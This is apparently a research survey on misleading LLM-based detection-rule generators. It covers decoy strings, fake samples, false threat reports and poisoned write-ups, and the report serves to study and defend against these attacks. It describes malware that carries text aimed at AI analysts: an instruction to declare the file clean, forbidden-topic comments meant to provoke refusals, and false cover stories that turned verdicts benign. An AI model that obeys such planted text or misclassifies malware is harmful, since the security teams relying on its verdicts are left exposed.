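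Prior knowledge can also hurt. In his lecture *Online learning*, Blum (2025) considers a learner that gives each possible signature a starting weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted vote. It makes at most log₂(1/*p*) mistakes, where *p* is the starting weight on the true signature. Equal weights on 65,536 signatures give the usual limit of 16 mistakes. A learner with good background knowledge might give the true signature a weight of 1/16, which lowers the limit to four. But if the attacker's decoys are so convincing that the true signature gets a weight of one in a million, the limit rises to 19, which is worse than with equal weights. Language models don't keep such a list or vote, so these numbers are only an illustration.

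This could happen with the Lion worm, whose two critical tokens are a few bytes that mean nothing to most readers. A language model that prefers strings with an obvious meaning might instead choose a decoy that looks like the name of a hacking tool.

Several of the theorem's other assumptions also fail for a language model, and mostly to the defender's disadvantage:

- The learner in the theorem updates after every mistake and remembers all its samples. A language model that writes each rule from scratch may not have seen the earlier failures, so the same trick could work on it repeatedly. The limit of 16 mistakes would no longer apply.
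- Every label in the theorem is correct, but the author of a false threat report can supply false ones.
- The samples in the theorem are only data, so it doesn't consider prompt injection.
- The true signature stays the same. This is reasonable for a worm that depends on one vulnerability, but not for malware files. In his survey, Blum, in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, notes that Winnow can follow a target that changes over time, but further changes can bring further mistakes.

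The attacker's best reply to a model that understands code would be decoys that look as meaningful as the strings the program needs. Suppose that Larkmoth's author has the program send "Copper Lantern 19" to the server along with the greeting, and the server ignores it. The code now uses the string, and a record of the program's behaviour would show it beside the greeting. However well the model reads the code, it can't tell which of the two the server requires, because the sample doesn't contain that information. The decoy therefore enlarges the reflecting set again, and the bounds grow with it.

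Defenders against worms could settle such questions by running the vulnerable program, as Vigilante did, because it was ordinary server software that anyone could install. With Larkmoth, the program that determines which strings matter runs on the attacker's server. A defender could send it the greeting without the decoy and see whether it replies, but the attacker controls the reply.

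## Can planted malware samples mislead a language model that writes rules?

Venkataraman and colleagues proved a minimum number of mistakes for a rule writer that learns only from the attacker's samples. A language model has also learned a lot about code in training, but this helps only if its input includes the parts of a sample that matter. Two systems from 2025 handle this differently. RuleLLM writes rules for malicious software packages from their source code, and Alibaba Cloud's LLMDYara writes rules for compiled programs.

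No published experiment appears to have planted decoys in malware samples and then measured the rules a language model wrote from them. The claims below about attacks on these two systems are therefore inferences from their designs, except where a named study provides evidence.

### How RuleLLM works

*Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents RuleLLM, which writes rules for detecting malicious open-source packages. Attackers publish these packages in public collections that programmers download from, such as PyPI, the main index for Python, often under names that resemble those of popular packages. RuleLLM writes rules in YARA and in Semgrep, a format for matching the structure of source code.

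RuleLLM first extracts each package's code and metadata, such as the name, version, author and dependencies. It cuts the code into short segments, which a smaller model called CodeBERT converts into lists of numbers that represent their content. A clustering algorithm then groups code with similar numbers, and RuleLLM discards any group whose internal similarity is below 0.85.

In the next stage, crafting, RuleLLM splits the code into blocks of up to about 4,000 characters, such as a single function, because many packages are too long for the model's input. It picks several blocks at random from one group and puts them in a prompt with the statement that the samples "are variants from the same malware family". The prompt also includes instructions to look for features such as network requests, encryption and suspicious file operations, and for warning signs in the metadata, such as an empty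 description or a version number of 0.0. The model returns a written analysis and a draft rule.

The model then refines its drafts by comparing them with the analysis and merging rules that overlap. In the last stage, which Zhang and colleagues call aligning, a compiler checks that each rule is valid. If a rule fails, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix it.

Zhang and colleagues tested RuleLLM on 1,633 malicious PyPI packages and 500 popular legitimate ones. Using GPT-4o, it produced 452 YARA rules and 311 Semgrep rules. Together they caught 91.8% of the malicious packages (the recall), and 85.2% of the packages they flagged were malicious (the precision). A collection of 4,574 existing YARA rules, mostly written for other kinds of threat, caught only 23.4%. Removing parts of the system gave these results:

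| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 62.9% | 56.8% |
| With error correction | 79.2% | 84.3% |
| With error correction and code blocks | 81.9% | 90.0% |
| Full system, including merging | 85.2% | 91.8% |

Error correction made the biggest difference, but it only makes rules valid and does not check whether they look for the right things.

The test set also inflated the precision figure, because it had more than three malicious packages for every legitimate one. The rules caught 91.8% of the 1,633 malicious packages, or about 1,500, so a precision of 85.2% implies about 260 false alarms, which is more than half of the 500 legitimate packages. The reported accuracy of 81.4% gives almost the same number. RuleLLM does not test its rules on harmless packages before it outputs them, so these false alarms arose without any attacker trying to cause them.

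In another test, RuleLLM wrote YARA rules from just two packages in each group, and the rules caught 90.3% of the remaining packages. Rules made from very few samples can therefore generalise well. But nobody had chosen each pair's common features to mislead RuleLLM.

### How LLMDYara works

Wang and Cheng presented LLMDYara at the Black Hat security conference in 2025. It begins by extracting three types of feature from a malware file:

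- Strings, including 17 types that often serve as traces of an attack.
- Functions, which it decompiles, or translates from machine code back into something like source code.
- DNAHash, a new hash-based feature for files whose strings are encrypted or whose code is too disguised to read.

LLMDYara then filters the features before the language model chooses among them. It removes strings that also occur in a collection of harmless files, and it removes functions that belong to the operating system or to common libraries. It ranks the remaining functions by signs of importance, such as being close to the program's starting point, using sensitive system features or referring to many strings.

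The model chooses which strings to use and labels functions by what they do. Wang and Cheng's team fine-tuned it because it sometimes chose unexpected strings or returned its answer in the wrong format. In one example, the model marks the lines that contain the core logic of a decryption routine. LLMDYara finds the matching machine code and can replace constants in it with wildcards, so the rule still works if the malware's author changes one of them.

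The main test of LLMDYara covered 151 recently active malware families. It used 17,435 samples for training, 58,156 for testing, and 2.3 million harmless files to check for false positives. According to Conference Intel's *LLMs-Driven Automated YARA Rules Generation with Explainable File Features & DNAHash*, a summary of the talk, LLMDYara caught more malware than yarGen and the statistical generator AutoYara, with significantly fewer false positives. The summary gives no figures for these comparisons.

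Both systems rely on their samples being trustworthy. RuleLLM treats similar blocks of code as coming from one family, and their shared features as good evidence of malice. LLMDYara's tests relied on family labels for samples from public collections such as VirusShare and MalwareBazaar, which exist to gather attackers' files.

### Grouping the samples

Grouping happens before the language model reads anything, so the model's understanding of code can't protect this stage.

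Grouping similar malware files is hard even without an attacker. *AutoPYara* compared ways of grouping about 71,000 malware files that an antivirus company had collected over eight years. Family labels from antivirus vendors covered most of the files but put dissimilar ones together, which led to more false positives. Similarity hashes, which are close for similar files, produced cleaner groups but left many files out.

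Noise injection would make this worse, because an attacker who got fake samples into a RuleLLM group could make the group less uniform. If the group's similarity fell below 0.85, RuleLLM would discard it, including the real malware, and the attacker would have prevented a rule without misleading the language model.

If the group survived, some of the fakes could end up in the prompt. Suppose Larkmoth is a Python package and its author adds ten fakes to the ten real samples. The fakes contain "Copper Lantern 19" and enough of Larkmoth's code to join the same group, but they never contact the server. If RuleLLM picks two of the twenty at random, the chance that both are real is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%. The chance that both are fake is the same, and then the prompt contains neither the path nor the greeting. The other 53% of the time, it contains one real sample and one fake.

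With one of each, a model that understands code could notice that only one program contacts a server and base its rule on that program. But telling the model that both samples belong to one family encourages it to look for what they share, which here includes the decoy.

A rule writer can avoid the problem by handling each sample separately. In *Trident*, the model writes rules from one behaviour report at a time, so fake samples can add useless rules but can't remove real features from the rules for genuine samples. However, the model can't compare samples to rule out coincidences, so a misleading feature can get into a rule even if it appears in only one sample.

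### Choosing what the model sees

RuleLLM's code blocks can stop the model from working out what a string does in the program.

Suppose Larkmoth defines the string "Copper Lantern 19" near the top of a long file, and the code that contacts the server comes much later. A model that sees only the block with the string can't tell whether the program sends it to the server or never uses it. The model would have to guess, and the string looks like the name of a hacking campaign.

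Zhang and colleagues show the model several similar blocks so that it doesn't rely on details of a single file. That works for accidental details, but not for Larkmoth's label, which is in every sample on purpose.

Padding also makes random selection less likely to pick the important code. If a package contains 20 padding blocks and one block that contacts the server, most random selections will miss the important one. Grouping limits this because RuleLLM draws blocks from a group of similar ones, but it will also write rules from any group of similar padding.

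LLMDYara selects functions more carefully, ranking highest those that seem important. However, an attacker can fake the signs it uses for ranking, such as a function's size and the number of strings it refers to. Its filter against harmless files removes ordinary library code but would not remove a decoy function that the attacker wrote from scratch.

### Judging which strings matter

A model's knowledge should help most at this stage. The model can recognise a comment, an unused variable or an ordinary error message, and it can use facts that the samples don't contain.

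*Trident* cites earlier research in which the word "Spotify" occurred in 3% of all samples in one collection of malware behaviour reports, and only in malicious ones. A statistical learner would treat the word as a sign of malware, but a language model has learned that Spotify is a music service. *Trident* suggests that such knowledge explains why its rules held up better over time than other methods, but doesn't test this directly. No attacker had planted the "Spotify" pattern, which was an accident of the data.

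Other evidence shows that models put incidental details in rules. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) examined language models that write network intrusion detection rules. Without examples of exploit code, almost none of the models put invented or irrelevant content in as many as 10% of their rules. Exploit examples made this more common, partly because they can contain IP addresses and ports that a model copies into its rule. An attacker can easily change an address, so a rule that relies on one has the same weakness as a rule that depends on a red herring, although nobody planted the addresses as bait in these tests.

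In a similar case, a RuleLLM rule about fake version numbers worked well on the test data, matching 568 of the malicious packages. But malware doesn't need an odd version number to run, so its author could avoid the rule by editing one line of the package. RuleLLM instructs the model to look for unusual version numbers.

An attacker has less freedom when rules are based on what the code does. LLMDYara could identify the function in Larkmoth that builds the greeting and sends it to the server. Larkmoth's author could rewrite that function, but the new version would still have to work. The author could remove "Copper Lantern 19" without breaking anything, even if the program also sent it to the server.

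Suppose the author wants to block a legitimate program and replaces the label with a phrase from that program, as in an allergy attack. A model would probably recognise a phrase from Microsoft Word, but would be much less likely to recognise one from accounting software that a single hospital uses. LLMDYara's filter removes the phrase only if the program is in its collection of harmless files, and RuleLLM has no such filter.

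Malicious packages already create this risk for RuleLLM, even when attackers aren't trying to mislead the model. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers often copy a legitimate package's description to mislead users. A model writing a rule for the malicious package might include the copied text, and the rule would then flag the legitimate package too.

### Refining the rule

In RuleLLM's refining stage, the model checks its draft rule against an analysis that it wrote from the same samples. If the analysis wrongly identifies "Copper Lantern 19" as the attackers' campaign name, a rule that requires that label will match the analysis, so the check will confirm the mistake.

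Merging rules can make the mistake worse. Under RuleLLM's guidelines, the model should remove whichever of two overlapping rules covers less. Suppose one draft rule requires Larkmoth's path and greeting, while another looks only for the label. If the malware author has also put the label in a second malware family, the label rule covers more samples, so the model may keep it and remove the sound rule. The malware author can then drop the label from both families, and the remaining rule will miss new samples of either.

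The guidelines also let the model join strings with "all of them" or "any of them". A rule that uses "all of them" misses Larkmoth once the attacker removes the decoy. If the rule uses "any of them" and the decoy was copied from legitimate software, it flags that software too. The compiler in the last stage would accept either version.

LLMDYara is probably better protected here because it combines different types of feature. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in an abstract for the talk that DNAHash keeps a rule usable when the other features are of low quality. But malware authors can push LLMDYara towards a rule based on the hash by encrypting every string and disguising the code. It is an open question whether they could then craft files that exploit the hash, as somebody exploited Microsoft's checksums in 2013.

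### Malware with text for AI analysts

The attacks described so far would work on a model that treats a sample purely as data. Some malware now also contains text written for the AI systems that analyse it. Most known cases seem to aim at stopping the analysis or changing its verdict, rather than at producing a wrong rule.

In June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded an unfinished piece of malware, which its author had named Skynet, to VirusTotal. It contained a message telling any AI system that read the code to abandon its instructions and report that the file was clean. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a test in which two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, ignored the message and continued their analysis. Check Point's *AI Evasion* reports that the attempt failed and that the company's test system still flagged the file as malicious. The *Skynet* entry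 in Malpedia, a public malware catalogue, includes a YARA rule for the file generated by yara-signator. This tool works from the program's code without a language model, so it has no instructions for the message to override.

Later attacks aimed more at making the model refuse. In June 2026, *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) described spyware that opened with a long comment about nuclear and biological weapons, along with fake system instructions. The computer skips comments when it runs the program, but if a scanner passes the start of the file to a language model, the model might refuse before it reaches the malicious code. According to the technical account that Schneier quotes, YARA rules and behavioural rules still work on the file.

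The security company ESET found a similar comment in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The comment was a request for help building a nuclear weapon, while the script was meant to install a program that would download more malware. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and took it as a sign that the group expected the target to use AI in its defences. ESET did not report that the comment had stopped any scanner.

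SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes malware with 38 fake system messages about problems such as a lack of memory. SentinelLABS linked the malware to North Korea and thought the messages were meant to make an AI agent give up or cut its analysis short.

If a model refuses to process a sample, it writes no rule for it, which leaves a gap in detection but doesn't create a bad rule. Refusals also happen without any planted text. When Trident's creators gave Gemini 500 behaviour reports from malware, it refused three of them as prohibited content. A security team can send every refusal to a person, but only if the system records refusals as failures. If it records "no threat found" instead, the team may never learn that the analysis didn't happen.

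A wrong verdict is harder to notice. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added a description to malware files that falsely presented them as parts of a legitimate security product. The description was in an added section that never ran, so the malware's behaviour did not change. Of 35 Windows files that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly called malicious, it called 30 benign once the description was added. Direct orders to give a benign verdict had not changed any of its verdicts.

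The attack was less effective against other models. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never labeled any of the 35 files benign, but GPT-5.5 Pro gave 71% of them a verdict weaker than malicious, usually "suspicious", and Claude did so for 43%. The attack was also less effective with Linux malware, where the cover story fitted the programs less well.

Choi and colleagues then told Gemini in its instructions that the attacker controlled the file's text and that the model should verify any claims in it about the file. In a new run, this warning cut the number of benign verdicts from 29 to 15. They concluded that the software around the model should check such claims separately, for instance by verifying a program's digital signature.

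A wrong verdict can affect rules indirectly. If a team uses a model to sort files before it writes rules, malware that the model misclassifies as benign never reaches the rule writer. If the team also adds those files to its benign pool, the pool would contain strings that the malware needs, and a filter like LLMDYara's could remove those strings from future rules. Choi and colleagues did not test rule writing, so this is an inference.

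Text aimed at AI analysts could also end up in a rule as a misleading feature, even if the model recognizes the trick. A sentence about nuclear weapons almost never occurs in ordinary software, so it looks like an excellent feature. A rule that required the GuardBreaker comment would catch that script, but UAC-0099 could evade the rule by rewording the comment, which has no effect on how the script runs.

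ALIBI's false descriptions create the opposite risk because they used the names of real products. If a rule writer treated the file as malicious and copied a product's name into its rule, the rule could block the real product.

### An experiment to settle the question

The closest existing studies each leave out part of the question. Choi and colleagues planted misleading text but measured its effect on verdicts rather than on rules. The copied addresses in *Beyond the Syntax* were accidental. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* measured how easily attackers could evade a finished rule, not whether they could mislead the model writing it.

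A direct test could use harmless programs that imitate malware and contact a server that the experimenters run. The experimenters would then know exactly which strings the server requires. They could invent the families from scratch, so that no model could have seen them in training, and prepare several versions of each:

- one with no decoy;
- one with a decoy that the program never uses;
- one with a decoy that the program sends and the server ignores;
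- one with fake samples mixed in;
- one with a phrase from a legitimate program.

Rule writers would receive ten samples of each version, as in the Larkmoth example. The experimenters would then create new samples without the decoys and count how many the rules still caught. They would also run the rules on the legitimate programs whose phrases they had borrowed. Running yarGen on the same samples would show how much a language model improves on string statistics. With 100 invented families for each version, the experimenters could measure the share of misled rules to within about ten percentage points.

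They should also vary the model's input. Giving it whole programs in some runs and 4,000-character blocks in others would show how much the blocks weaken its judgement. Leaving out the statement that all samples belong to one family would test whether that statement makes noise injection easier.

The most informative comparison would be between decoys the program never uses and decoys it sends to the server. A model that reads code well should leave the unused ones out of its rules. If it regularly includes the ones that are sent, attackers could mislead it even though it understands the code, by adding a line or two to their program that sends the decoy.

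## Can a false threat report lead to a false rule?

Someone writing a threat report can describe a command that no attacker ever ran, whereas a decoy in a malware sample has to be in the sample. A rule writer that has only the report can't tell whether the command is real.

No published experiment appears to have given a rule-writing model deliberately false reports and measured the rules it produced. But researchers have altered threat reports and checked which attack techniques language models found in them, and have given false write-ups to AI agents that plan attacks on vulnerable software. Applying these results to rule-writing models is an inference, but the design of current systems makes it fairly plausible.

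### How AutoSigma turns a report into rules

AutoSigma, the system in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection*, writes Sigma rules from threat reports. It is one of several. Chakraborty and colleagues also list LLMCloudHunter, for example, which works from reports on attacks against cloud services. AutoSigma goes through a report in five steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model reads the report in segments. It picks out the attackers, malware, vulnerabilities and indicators, which are specific traces such as IP addresses and file names. It also matches the described behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.
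2. **Enrichment.** AutoSigma looks up what it found in outside databases. For a vulnerability, it fetches the description, severity and affected software from a collection of more than 277,000 records. For a hacking group, it fetches the tools and techniques that ATT&CK lists.
3. **Splitting.** The model divides the attack into steps, and each step gets its own rule. A report on the group APT41 yielded three: finding a vulnerable Citrix device, exploiting it, and downloading a malicious program over FTP.
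4. **Template matching.** AutoSigma compares each step with more than 3,600 rules in SigmaHQ, the public Sigma library, and retrieves those closest in meaning.
5. **Drafting and review.** One model adapts the template to the attack step. Another scores the draft, and if the score is below 8 out of 10, sends it back with comments, for up to five rounds.

No step checks whether the report is true. The paper assumes that reports are "authentic and not intentionally manipulated" and that the outside databases are correct. It concedes that in practice security teams should treat outside reports as untrusted, but leaves manipulation to future work.

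A rule that faithfully repeats a false report should pass the review step. The reviewing model has to check whether the rule accurately detects the attack, but its only information about the attack comes from the report.

The published results for AutoSigma's review step measure whether rules convert into working log searches. On five reports about APT41, adding a reviewer raised the conversion rate from 85–87% to 100% with cloud models, and from about 50% to 76% with a smaller local model. These figures don't show whether any rule describes a real attack or has sound detection logic. When *Sigma-Hunter* compared language models on Sigma rules, several wrote correctly formatted rules with weak detection logic.

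AutoSigma's other strengths would also help an attacker who plants a false report. With cloud models, its rules included about 95% of the indicators named in the reports, compared with 18% for ChatGPT alone, and they would presumably include false indicators at a similar rate. Enrichment could then add more errors. If a false report blamed APT41 for someone else's attack, AutoSigma would look up APT41's real tools and techniques and could write rules for activity that was not part of the attack. Even for genuine reports, it added between 4 and 12 techniques that each report had not mentioned.

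### What a false report could put into a rule

Suppose Larkmoth's author publishes the first report on Larkmoth, under the name of an invented security researcher. The report says that the malware always starts with the option `--lantern`. A model might write this detection section for a Sigma rule:

```
detection:
    selection:
        Image|endswith: '\larkmoth.exe'
        CommandLine|contains: '--lantern'
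    condition: selection
```

`Image` is the program's file, and both lines must match. If the real malware never uses the option, the rule never fires. This is a red herring attack, but it is easier than planting a decoy in samples. A rule built on a planted decoy catches the samples it came from, so the attacker has to drop the decoy later to evade the rule. The `--lantern` rule can miss every copy of Larkmoth from the start. But a defender who gets a genuine sample can run it and see that the option is missing.

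A false report could also be used for an allergy attack, which makes a rule flag legitimate activity. The report could say that Larkmoth's operators control victims' machines through a certain remote-support program, or that the malware fetches files from a certain supplier's domain. A rule based on that claim would flag everyone who uses the program or buys from the supplier. Mistakes like this already do harm without an attacker. In *A SoK for SoCs*, a review of how organisations produce and share threat intelligence, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) note that wrongly extracted indicators cause false positives for everyone who receives them. A model may well know that a remote-support program is legitimate, but the report could still be true, because real intruders often use legitimate tools.

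A report could also persuade the rule writer that there is nothing to detect, for instance by claiming that Larkmoth can't run on current versions of Windows. An attacker could imitate noise injection by publishing several reports that disagree, so a system that looks for what the reports share would miss the true details.

An honest analyst can write a false report. *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026), a study of extracting attack techniques from reports, gives the example of the Olympic Destroyer malware of 2018, whose makers built it to resemble another group's work and so mislead investigators. An analyst fooled by such a trick would publish the false claim under a trusted company's name, and a rule writer that accepted only trusted publishers would accept it. Language models may introduce errors of their own. Only 3 of the 18 practitioners whom Vasan and colleagues surveyed used them to produce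 shareable intelligence, but in the pilot studies the models struggled to support every claim with the evidence they had.

These attacks aren't prompt injections, because the report contains no instructions to the model. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents whose software tools return plausible but wrong data, and notes that defences against planted instructions don't apply to them. A filter that looks for hidden commands would not catch these false reports.

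### Why random noise is not a test of lying

The AutoSigma paper describes a test on damaged reports, in which characters were changed at random. The resulting rules were then compared with those from the clean report, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Similarity stayed above 0.98 with 10% noise, then fell to about 0.85 at 25%, 0.75 at 50% and 0.53 at 75%. The paper calls this strong robustness to minor disturbances, which is fair, but the result has little bearing on deliberate falsehood.

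Random noise removes information without adding anything coherent, so a reader or a language model can usually reconstruct a garbled command from the surrounding text. But a false command is legible, and the surrounding text supports it. The attacker also needs to change very little. A few words in a ten-page report could decide whether a rule works, while 10% noise would be spread over thousands of characters that mostly don't matter.

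The similarity score may also fail to reveal a false rule. If 10% noise means that one character in ten changes, a 17-character string such as "Copper Lantern 19" would stay intact only about one time in six (0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17). Yet the rules scored above 0.98, so either the model repaired most of the damaged strings or the score barely drops when a string is wrong. In the second case, a rule with one false condition could score close to 1 and never match anything.

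In a more suitable test, Jin and Shin took 31 threat reports in which people had marked the ATT&CK techniques, and used a language model to alter the text in three ways without changing the correct answers. In one version they added plausible statements that credited the attackers with techniques they hadn't used. In another they mixed in passages from unrelated reports. In the third they reworded true descriptions to make the techniques harder to recognise.

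The ARBITRA researchers compared their system with GPT-5.5, which read each report in one pass. In ARBITRA, three fine-tuned models read the whole report and propose techniques. The system accepts any technique that all three propose. For each of the others, the models write arguments for and against, and another model scores the arguments.

| Version of the reports | GPT-5.5 precision | GPT-5.5 recall | ARBITRA precision | ARBITRA recall |
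|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.335 | 0.561 | 0.722 | 0.635 |
| False statements added | 0.266 | 0.512 | 0.662 | 0.576 |
| Passages from other reports added | 0.278 | 0.504 | 0.657 | 0.551 |
| True techniques reworded | 0.320 | 0.511 | 0.696 | 0.545 |

False statements cut GPT-5.5's precision by about a fifth and ARBITRA's by 8%, so false claims do get through, but a system that requires evidence, like ARBITRA, accepts fewer of them. Even with no attacker, on average about two-thirds of the techniques GPT-5.5 named were wrong, which is a larger error than the false statements caused. Rewording mostly hurt recall. ARBITRA can reject a bad proposal, but it can't recover a technique that none of its models proposed.

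ARBITRA's models debate whether a technique "is present in this document", not whether the attackers used it. This works against a few false statements in an otherwise true report, because the rest of the report doesn't support them. But an entirely false report could supply all the evidence ARBITRA requires.

### Security agents given false write-ups

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, studied a language model agent that planned how to exploit a vulnerable program. Before planning, the agent searched a collection of 8,651 security write-ups and added the best matches to the model's input, a technique known as retrieval. The researchers wrote false write-ups, which took 30 to 60 minutes each, and added them to a private copy of the collection. Each relied on a false claim, such as that some safeguard made the flaw impossible to exploit.

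Park and colleagues' main targets were 11 hacking challenges from a site called Dreamhack, in which the player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program. Most writing about these challenges is in Korean, so an agent would find little in English to contradict a false claim. The researchers counted a claim as adopted if the agent's plan depended on something that appeared only in the false write-up.

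Claude Opus 4 and the newer Opus 4.6 both rejected some of the false claims when given the write-up directly. Other claims fooled only Opus 4, and some fooled both models. When nothing competed with the false write-up, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each adopted its claim in all nine challenges tried, and Claude did so in all five of its challenges.

Park and colleagues then let the agent search the collection with its usual tools, after removing correct write-ups where necessary. The false document often ranked at or near the top of the results. When the attack failed, it was usually because the agent had read the document and rejected it. One challenge depended on how the database SQLite writes its log. Claude had believed the false claim when given it directly, but in the full set-up the agent rejected the claim after also finding code that contradicted it. Another challenge involved a false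 claim about how a standard Linux library interprets internet addresses. Nothing in the challenge's files contradicted it, and the agent believed it both times.

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with 11 real vulnerabilities, using Opus 4.6:

| Vulnerabilities | What the model could draw on | False claims adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkins, Log4Shell, Spring4Shell | Extensive public documentation from before its training ended | 0 of 3 |
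| React, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle E-Business Suite, WSUS, OpenSSL, Apache Tika | Little, as these became public after its training | 7 of 7 |
| Redis | No documentation of the flaw, but general knowledge of how Redis isolates scripts | 0 of 1 |

Severity made no difference to whether the agent accepted a false claim. Log4Shell and the React flaw both have the maximum score of 10.0 on the standard severity scale, but the agent rejected the false claim about Log4Shell and accepted the one about React. An older model had also accepted the claim about Redis.

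### The verification boundary

Park and colleagues attribute these results to what the agent could use to check a claim. Their scheme, called the verification boundary, divides claims into three levels. The last column of this table applies the levels to an imagined report on Larkmoth.

| Level | What could settle the claim | What the agents did | Similar claim about Larkmoth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-verifiable | Files the agent already has | Rejected it | "The program contains the string LMHELLO", if the rule writer has a sample |
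| Knowledge-verifiable | Something the model learned in training | Depended on the model | "Larkmoth installs a malicious program called Microsoft Word" |
| Runtime-dependent | The behaviour of software or systems the agent can't observe | Adopted it | "The server replies only if the greeting includes Copper Lantern 19" |

A claim's level depends on both the agent and the claim. An agent can easily check the statement about LMHELLO, but only if it has a sample of Larkmoth. Newer models know more, so some claims that fooled an older model become knowledge-verifiable, as happened with Redis. But a better model still can't inspect a server it has no access to, so Park and colleagues expect runtime-dependent claims to remain a problem as models improve.

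They also found that agents consistently believed runtime-dependent claims when the attacker's document was the only available source on a question, which they call an information monopoly. Agents adopted these claims less often when there was some competing evidence, and never when there was strong evidence from code or training. False reports about new vulnerabilities are therefore the most likely to be believed, since nobody has had time to publish better evidence.

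The scheme is useful, but the match between levels and results is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because Park and colleagues assigned the levels for the real vulnerabilities partly by whether the agent had believed the claim. They classed the Redis claim as knowledge-verifiable after Opus 4.6 rejected it, so that case could hardly have counted against the scheme. A stricter test would fix the level of every claim before running any agent. "Runtime-dependent" also covers some claims that an agent could have checked with more effort. None of the agents tried to identify the exact library version in use or run an experiment on it.

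Still, the gap between 0 of 3 and 7 of 7 doesn't depend on the labels. The sample is small and the vulnerabilities differ in many ways besides documentation, but the pattern is unlikely to be pure chance.

### Warnings and second sources

Park and colleagues tried two defences. One, verification prompting, told the agent to separate claims it could check against the available files from those it couldn't. On five challenges with runtime-dependent claims, adoption of the false claim fell from 100% to zero in four and to about zero in the fifth. The agent marked the false claim as unverified and went back to a plan based on the program's source code.

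That is a very strong result, but it depended on the source code being available. Marking a claim as unverified makes the agent more cautious, but if the false document is all it has, it still won't know what is true.

The other defence was to retrieve several documents and compare them. This reduced adoption substantially when correct documents existed, though Park and colleagues give no figure. It did nothing under an information monopoly, where there was no correct document to find. The researchers also point out that an attacker could publish several false documents that agree with one another, but they didn't test this.

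Restricting an agent to established sources would keep out most false write-ups, but it would also make the agent useless for vulnerabilities that only blogs and forums have covered so far. Park and colleagues recommend that when a plan depends on a single claim that the agent can't verify, the system should look for more evidence or ask a person.

### What carries over to a rule writer

An analyst who pastes a false report into a rule-writing assistant recreates the simplest version of the experiment, in which the model receives the false document directly. The attacker doesn't have to get the report into the search results, because the analyst has already chosen it. AutoSigma also takes in the report directly. It consults outside databases too, but a new malware family won't be in them, so the first report on Larkmoth would be almost its only source of information about the malware.

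The errors Park and colleagues saw could also occur in rule writing. Some agents dismissed a real vulnerability, as a rule writer might decide that no rule was needed. Others pursued a route that didn't exist, as a rule writer might write a rule for an invented command. Others kept the right general idea but got the details wrong. A rule with the same flaw would use the correct log source but a condition that never matches.

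Threat reports are probably harder to check than the claims in these experiments. Many describe what intruders did inside a victim's network, and only the victim and its investigators have the records. A rule writer who has a malware sample can check claims about its contents and, with a safe place to run it, some claims about its behaviour. But an intrusion that used only stolen passwords and ordinary administration tools may leave no sample to check.

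Verification prompting might work less well too. The agents could still plan from source code after discarding a false claim, but a rule writer that discards every unverified claim in a report may have nothing left to use. Keeping only part of the report can also make the rule worse. In an example from *Sigma-Hunter*, the correct rule flagged the download tool curl when its command line contained `file:///`, a prefix for reading local files. One model kept the prefix condition but left out the one about curl, so its rule would have matched unrelated programs. A rule writer that removes a true condition because it can't verify it may reduce the risk of missing an attack but cause many false alarms.

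An agent's mistake is also easier to notice than a mistake in a detection rule. If the agent's plan is wrong, it fails to break into the program, and somebody will notice. A rule with an invented condition raises no alerts, but neither does a good rule when no attack is under way.

There is some evidence that human readers don't reliably catch false reports either. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, describes an earlier study in which professional threat hunters were as likely to accept fake threat intelligence as real threat intelligence, and judged most of the fakes to be true. Only ten people took part, so the exact rate means little. But the threat hunters faced the same difficulty as the models, since the text alone often doesn't contain what a reader would need to refute it.

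### Do filters keep fake reports out?

Systems that collect threat intelligence from social media and blogs usually filter it first, since most posts have nothing to do with security. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) tested whether fake text could get past such filters. They had a language model rewrite about 11,000 genuine security posts from Twitter so that each still sounded like a security warning but no longer concerned security. Three professionals removed the 1,340 least convincing rewrites.

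A classifier built for the task accepted 97% of the fakes as security-related. GPT-4o, which had written fakes itself, accepted 75%, and GPT-5-mini accepted 68%. Longer passages based on threat reports gave nearly the same results. The specialised classifier's figure is probably inflated, because Shafee and colleagues refined their instructions for writing the fakes until most of them got past that classifier.

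The experiment shows that these filters rely on vocabulary and style. It doesn't measure how well they catch lies about security, which they aren't designed to do. A false report on Larkmoth is still about security, so even a perfect relevance filter would let it in.

Shafee and colleagues also looked at what happens when a system retrains its filter on text it has accepted. They added 9,402 fakes, labelled as genuine, to the specialised classifier's training data over seven rounds. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.93 after the first 500 fakes to 0.90 after 4,500 and 0.57 at the end, when nearly half of the posts labelled as security-related were fake. An attacker who wants one bad rule does not need to plant this many fakes.

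In another test, they produced ten rewordings of each genuine security post, about 110,000 in all, and the classifier accepted 88%. The rewordings carried real information, so accepting them wasn't an error. But a defence that compares sources by counting documents would count ten sources where there was one, just as a count of antivirus detections goes up when vendors copy each other.

### Public rules as a third input

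Language models also learn from rules that other people have written, so an attacker has a third way to mislead them, besides samples and reports. AutoSigma downloads its SigmaHQ templates each time it runs, with no manual check, so a misleading rule in the library could affect new rules the same day. If the library's maintainers removed that rule, the next run would no longer use it.

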